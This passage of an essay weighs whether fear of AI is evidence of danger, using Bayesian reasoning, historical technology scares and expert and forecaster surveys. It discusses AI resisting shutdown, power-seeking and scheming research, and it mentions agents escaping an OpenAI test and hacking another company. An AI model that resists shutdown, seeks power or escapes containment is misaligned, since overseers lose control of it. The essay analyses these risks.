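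If people were equally likely to be afraid in either case, the debunking argument would succeed completely, and the estimate would stay at 5% rather than fall to zero. Removing a bad reason for believing something doesn't supply a reason for believing the opposite, and many people who explain the fear of AI by psychology seem to forget this.

A debunking argument also doesn't affect a person's other reasons for a belief. A man might first worry about AI because of *The Terminator* and later read the argument that many goals give a machine reason to avoid shutdown. To debunk his belief now, a critic would have to show that he finds the argument convincing only because the film had already frightened him. Frightened people do sometimes accept weak arguments, and frightened researchers may design tests that are bound to produce alarming results, as Summerfield and colleagues suspected of some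 research on AI scheming. If such tests would often give the same result with a harmless system, the ratio might be 2 instead of 4, and the estimate would rise only to 9.5%. If people are afraid because they have heard about the test, treating their fear as further evidence would count the test twice.

### Calm has causes too

The same questions apply to people who dismiss the danger. Some of them have money in AI companies. Others are sure that only humans can think, so they never ask what a thinking machine would do. Turing suspected this of the intellectuals of his day. Suppose an investor would call AI safe with probability 0.7 if it were safe and 0.6 if it were dangerous. His reassurance would lower our 5% estimate only to 4.3%. Financial interest is also an unreliable explanation, because people use it to explain both why companies play down the danger and why their leaders exaggerate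 it.

A subtler cause of calm is the habit of expecting tomorrow to be much like today. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues studied a group of sceptics, most of them superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). They found that the sceptics were somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which made rapid human extinction seem unlikely.

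This habit is often a good one. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Rosenberg works, held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists predicted events related to threats to humanity. Answers are now known for 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving trends or unlikely events.

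But expecting continuity failed badly on AI. The superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems did it in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for the specialists. Expecting continuity still deserves some weight, but less in a field where it has recently done poorly.

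### Dread has a mixed record

Past technologies give some idea of how well fear matches danger. Nuclear power is the usual example of too much fear. Our World in Data, a research website, estimates that accidents and air pollution cause about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal, 18 from oil, 3 from gas and 0.03 from nuclear power. (A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year.) The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima, but it depends on how many later cancers are attributed to Chernobyl. Even a very high estimate of 60,000 deaths, spread over the roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours that reactors have produced, would raise it only to about 0.6, a fortieth of the figure for coal.

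Public fear pushed regulators to be strict, and strict regulation is one reason the number of deaths is low, so these numbers don't show that the fear was useless.

In 1974, biologists led by Paul Berg held back some of their recombinant DNA experiments because they worried that bacteria carrying foreign genes might escape and cause disease. The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, under safeguards that were stricter for experiments they judged riskier. Some safeguards were physical, and others relied on bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Researchers then tested the feared danger by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The US government began to relax its rules in 1979, and in 1982 it approved human insulin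 made by modified bacteria.

Genetically modified food never won the public over in the same way. In a 2015 comparison by the Pew Research Center, 88% of scientists in a large American association thought it safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults. A year later the US National Academies reviewed about 900 publications and found no good evidence that the modified crops on sale were worse for health than conventional ones. They did find that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a serious problem on farms, though this was not the harm most people feared.

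People have also feared some things much too little. In 1898 a British factory inspector described the harm done by asbestos dust, but Britain didn't ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to asbestos in workplaces. In 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that made the additive for leaded petrol, but sales of the petrol stopped only briefly. For decades Robert Kehoe, a scientist whose laboratory the industry funded, assured officials that ordinary exposure to lead was harmless. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

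Asbestos and leaded petrol had few of the features that produce dread. They were useful and familiar, and they harmed people slowly and one at a time. Financial interest can also make people calm about a risk. Robert Kehoe, who defended the safety of leaded petrol, was paid by the industry that made it.

We can't calculate an error rate from five cases, especially since people remember them because they illustrate a mistake. The fear of nuclear weapons, though, doesn't look like a mistake. The record also can't include a fear of human extinction that came true, since nobody would be left to write it down. The cases do support putting the two probabilities of fear close together, as in the worked example, because people have been very frightened of fairly safe things and relaxed about deadly ones. Their fear is therefore weak evidence either way.

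### How to test a particular worry

The argument over recombinant DNA progressed when researchers turned a vague fear into a claim they could test on mice. Nobody can test a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, but we can still make a worry about one more specific. One such worry is that an AI will hate being controlled and fight for its freedom.

One way to separate them is to restate the claim without mental words such as "hate" and "freedom". The claim then becomes roughly the case of the coffee robot, which would stop people switching it off only to finish its task. If no claim is left without those words, the worry needs separate evidence that the machine has such feelings. But it is possible to remove too much. A word like "plan" can simply mean that a system compares the likely results of its actions, and leaving it out would describe the system as if it were a lawnmower, an error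 called mechanomorphism.

One way to separate the fear from the risk is to imagine a company or a virus in place of the AI. A company may lobby against a law that would close it down, because it can't make a profit once it has closed. We can believe this without imagining that the company hates anyone, so the claim that an AI might resist being shut down doesn't depend on hatred either. But a company's staff can resign or talk to journalists, courts can dissolve it, and it can't copy itself overnight. A virus can copy itself but can't plan. If AI still seems more dangerous after the comparison, we should check whether the extra worry comes from its speed, copying and planning, which are good reasons for it, or from its human voice, which isn't.

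The swap can also expose complacency. If a laboratory announced that it had made a new virus that its staff didn't fully understand and that had twice escaped containment, few people would be reassured to hear that the virus had no feelings.

**List the premises.** The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided the argument into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps were true:

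| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI that plans and is highly capable | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than tempting ones that do | 40% |
| Some of the systems people use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until people have permanently lost power | 40% |
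| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These probabilities multiply to about 5%, although Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. None of the steps requires the AI to feel anything. The list is more useful than the total because critics who object to the whole argument as science fiction can say which step they reject, and someone who thinks the third step deserves 80% can see that this doubles the total.

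The method can make almost anything look unlikely if the list of steps is long enough, because people rarely give any single step a probability close to 100%. It also covers only one route to disaster, and there may be others, such as a dictator using an obedient AI. Rosenberg and colleagues found that people worried about AI gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for prediction.

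One way to separate the fear from the risk is to name observations that would change the estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups to do this in 2023. The table gives the typical estimates of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| If this happened by 2030 | Who answered | How likely they thought it was | Their estimate of catastrophe would go |
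|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Sceptics | 1% | from 0.1% to 1% |
| An AI acting on its own influences the result of a democratic election | Sceptics | 0.4% | from 0.1% to 1.5% |
| AIs kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | Sceptics | 0.2% | from 0.1% to 1.3% |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | Sceptics | 5% | from 0.1% to 0.05% |
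| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | Worried participants | 11.5% | from 25% to 40% |
| Experts agree on a solution in principle to making AI do what people intend | Worried participants | 5% | from 25% to 2% |

Even if AIs had killed large numbers of people on two occasions, the typical sceptic would still have put the chance of existential catastrophe at only 1.3%. Many sceptics thought killing everyone would be extremely hard, however hostile or powerful the AI was.

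Anyone who would become more worried after a bad result also has to become less worried after a good one. One worried participant whose estimates met this requirement put the chance of a catastrophe at 30%, and thought it 55% likely that evaluators would find the dangerous abilities in the table's first row. The 30% estimate would rise to 35% if they did and fall to about 24% if they didn't, and the weighted average of the two is 30%. Someone who sees a well-behaved AI as safe and a badly behaved one as merely confused, or who finds good and bad behaviour equally sinister, isn't treating behaviour as evidence.

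It also helps to fix the wording in advance. The 2026 incident in which agents escaped from OpenAI's test and hacked another company is clearly relevant to the first row of the table. But hacking a company is not the same as copying oneself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, so without a written standard each side could claim that the incident proved it right.

### What experts and forecasters estimate

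Estimates from many people who have thought about the subject should be better than one person's guess. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously, saw one another's ratings and reasons, and could then change their answers. On average, they gave 18 of 24 risks from AI at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments took no additional measures.

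The definition of catastrophe here is broad. It includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or severe damage to something like democracy or privacy. Cybercrime reported to the FBI cost nearly $21 billion in 2025, so a large enough wave of fraud could count as a catastrophe without anyone dying. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks were already causing more damage than that every year.

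It would also be a mistake to combine the risks as if they were independent. They overlap, since an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could fall under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and one disaster could make another more likely. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, treating them as independent would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way.

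The experts put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5%, the highest of the 24 risks. With practical, cost-effective precautions, that estimate fell to 12%, and the estimate for misaligned AI fell by eight points to 9%. All 24 stayed above 5%. The five most severe risks also included competition between developers, the concentration of power and false information. None of these requires a machine with human feelings, and people do much of the harm themselves.

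The 2022 tournament covered much larger disasters. Its AI figures, summarized by the researcher Rose Hadshar, come from superforecasters and specialists. The newest estimates are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June that also included members of the public. The table compares the results and includes the definitions, which are often missing from headlines.

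| Source | Event | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | Superforecasters 70%, experts 62%, public 35% |
| Saeri and colleagues | AI's dangerous capabilities cause over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm by 2030 | Experts 21.5% |
| Hadshar | AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Superforecasters 2.13%, experts 12% |
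| Forecasting Research Institute | The same | Experts 2% if AI progress by 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Hadshar | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%, experts 3% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | AI causes extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 | Sceptics 0.12%, worried experts 20% |

Much of the variation comes from the definitions. Fifty deaths and human extinction are very different events, so someone could give a high figure for one and a tiny figure for the other without contradiction. The "rapid" scenario is also demanding, since it requires AI to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. But in the last row, two groups answered the same question with figures that differ by a factor of more than 150.

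### Why they disagree

Ignorance of the other side's arguments doesn't explain the gap. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tournament's participants had incentives to share their best arguments for four months, but neither side moved the other much. In the follow-up by Rosenberg and colleagues, 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The worried group's estimate had fallen from 25% to 20%, though several members gave reasons unrelated to the discussion, such as governments taking more notice of AI. The sceptics' estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%.

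The worried group and the sceptics both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work. But the typical worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the typical sceptic expected this in 2450. The worried group put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. So the sceptics mostly accepted that AI could do harm, but they expected any disaster to come later and to leave more survivors.

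Some sceptics talked about AI becoming "sentient", but the two groups mainly disagreed about how fast AI would improve, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The worried group often argued from the history of species, pointing out that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. The sceptics argued from the slowness of most change. Neither comparison obviously fits a machine that people are building on purpose.

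The tournament's results so far show almost no relationship between accuracy on short-term questions and views about long-term risk, so they don't help us judge whether the calmer or the more worried forecasters are right. The superforecasters' failure to foresee AI progress is a reason to doubt their sense of timing, but it doesn't show that the specialists' estimates of extinction risk are right. Questions that resolve in 2030 may help more.

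Opponents in disputes outside AI also fail to agree. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars in other disputes who had worked with their opponents. Only about 34% said clearly that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said no one's had, and most of the rest called it complicated.

### Experts have feelings too

None of these methods removes the influence of psychology. Saeri and colleagues invited specialists in AI risk and also let people nominate themselves, and someone who already thinks AI is dangerous is more likely to make a career of studying it. This doesn't make the specialists wrong, because people also choose to study real dangers. But their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people chosen at random from everyone who understands the technology. Forecasters may also anchor on numbers they have seen. The tournament's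 reading material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%.

People also follow the views of peers they trust. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for the question whose answer would teach each group the most. For the sceptics, it was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030. For the worried group, it was whether well-known safety researchers would become less worried. Following peers can be sensible, because a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something. But if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds first, the group's view can stay the same for a long time.

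One result from the MIT study suggests that experts' feelings about a risk may differ from their judgement of it. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth of 24 risks when experts chose the three that concerned them most, but only twentieth for severity. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines this category to include anthropomorphizing AI and forming inappropriate relationships with it. Perhaps experts, like other people, are struck by what they see every day. The comparison isn't exact, because every expert chose top concerns but only those with relevant knowledge rated each risk's severity.

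Researchers can also compare experts with the public. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 119 academics who work on AI and 1,100 members of the German public to rate 71 possible developments in the next ten years. The scores run from −100 to +100 and are not probabilities. The public thought it unlikely that AI would destroy humanity (−20), but the academics thought it far less likely (−76). The public leaned towards expecting AI that humans could no longer control (+18), while the academics leaned against it (−24). Risk also weighed more heavily in the public's overall opinion of AI, with perceived benefits counting about twice as much as perceived risks, compared with about three times as much for the academics.

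Both groups gave some odd answers, which makes it hard to conclude that the public is frightened and the experts are level-headed. The public rated the value of AI destroying humanity at −43.4 and of AI making people lonely at −43.5, though hardly anyone can think these equally bad. The academics distinguished the two (−81 and −48), yet they gave a higher risk score to an AI that knows everything about them (74) than to one that destroys humanity (31). They may have been taking likelihood into account, or simply reporting how uncomfortable each phrase made them. Brauner and colleagues accept that quick ratings of short phrases capture feelings more than careful thought, for experts as well as the public.

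It also matters who counts as an expert. More than half of these academics said they were well informed or had basic knowledge, not that they were experts. They saw less risk than the public, whereas the specialists in the 2022 tournament saw much more than the superforecasters did. The public isn't always the most worried group, either. It gave the lowest estimate of a major accident in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. But people can expect fewer disasters and still dislike where things are going. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that only 42% of the public expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters.

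### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Some critics object to the consequences of the fear rather than its causes, arguing that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, false information and lost jobs. Even if they were right, this would be a reason to talk about extinction less, but it would have no bearing on how likely extinction is.

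Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people still considered more likely than catastrophe.

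In the second experiment, people who had read headlines about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The headlines also seemed to make present harms look more likely. Neither effect appeared in the larger third experiment.

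There is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about biased or unreliable AI. But the experiments measured opinions right after a short reading, not the effect of years of coverage. They also didn't cover the choices of governments and charities. The critics' objection is more plausible there, because an official has to divide one research budget, while a reader can worry about extinction and discrimination at the same time.
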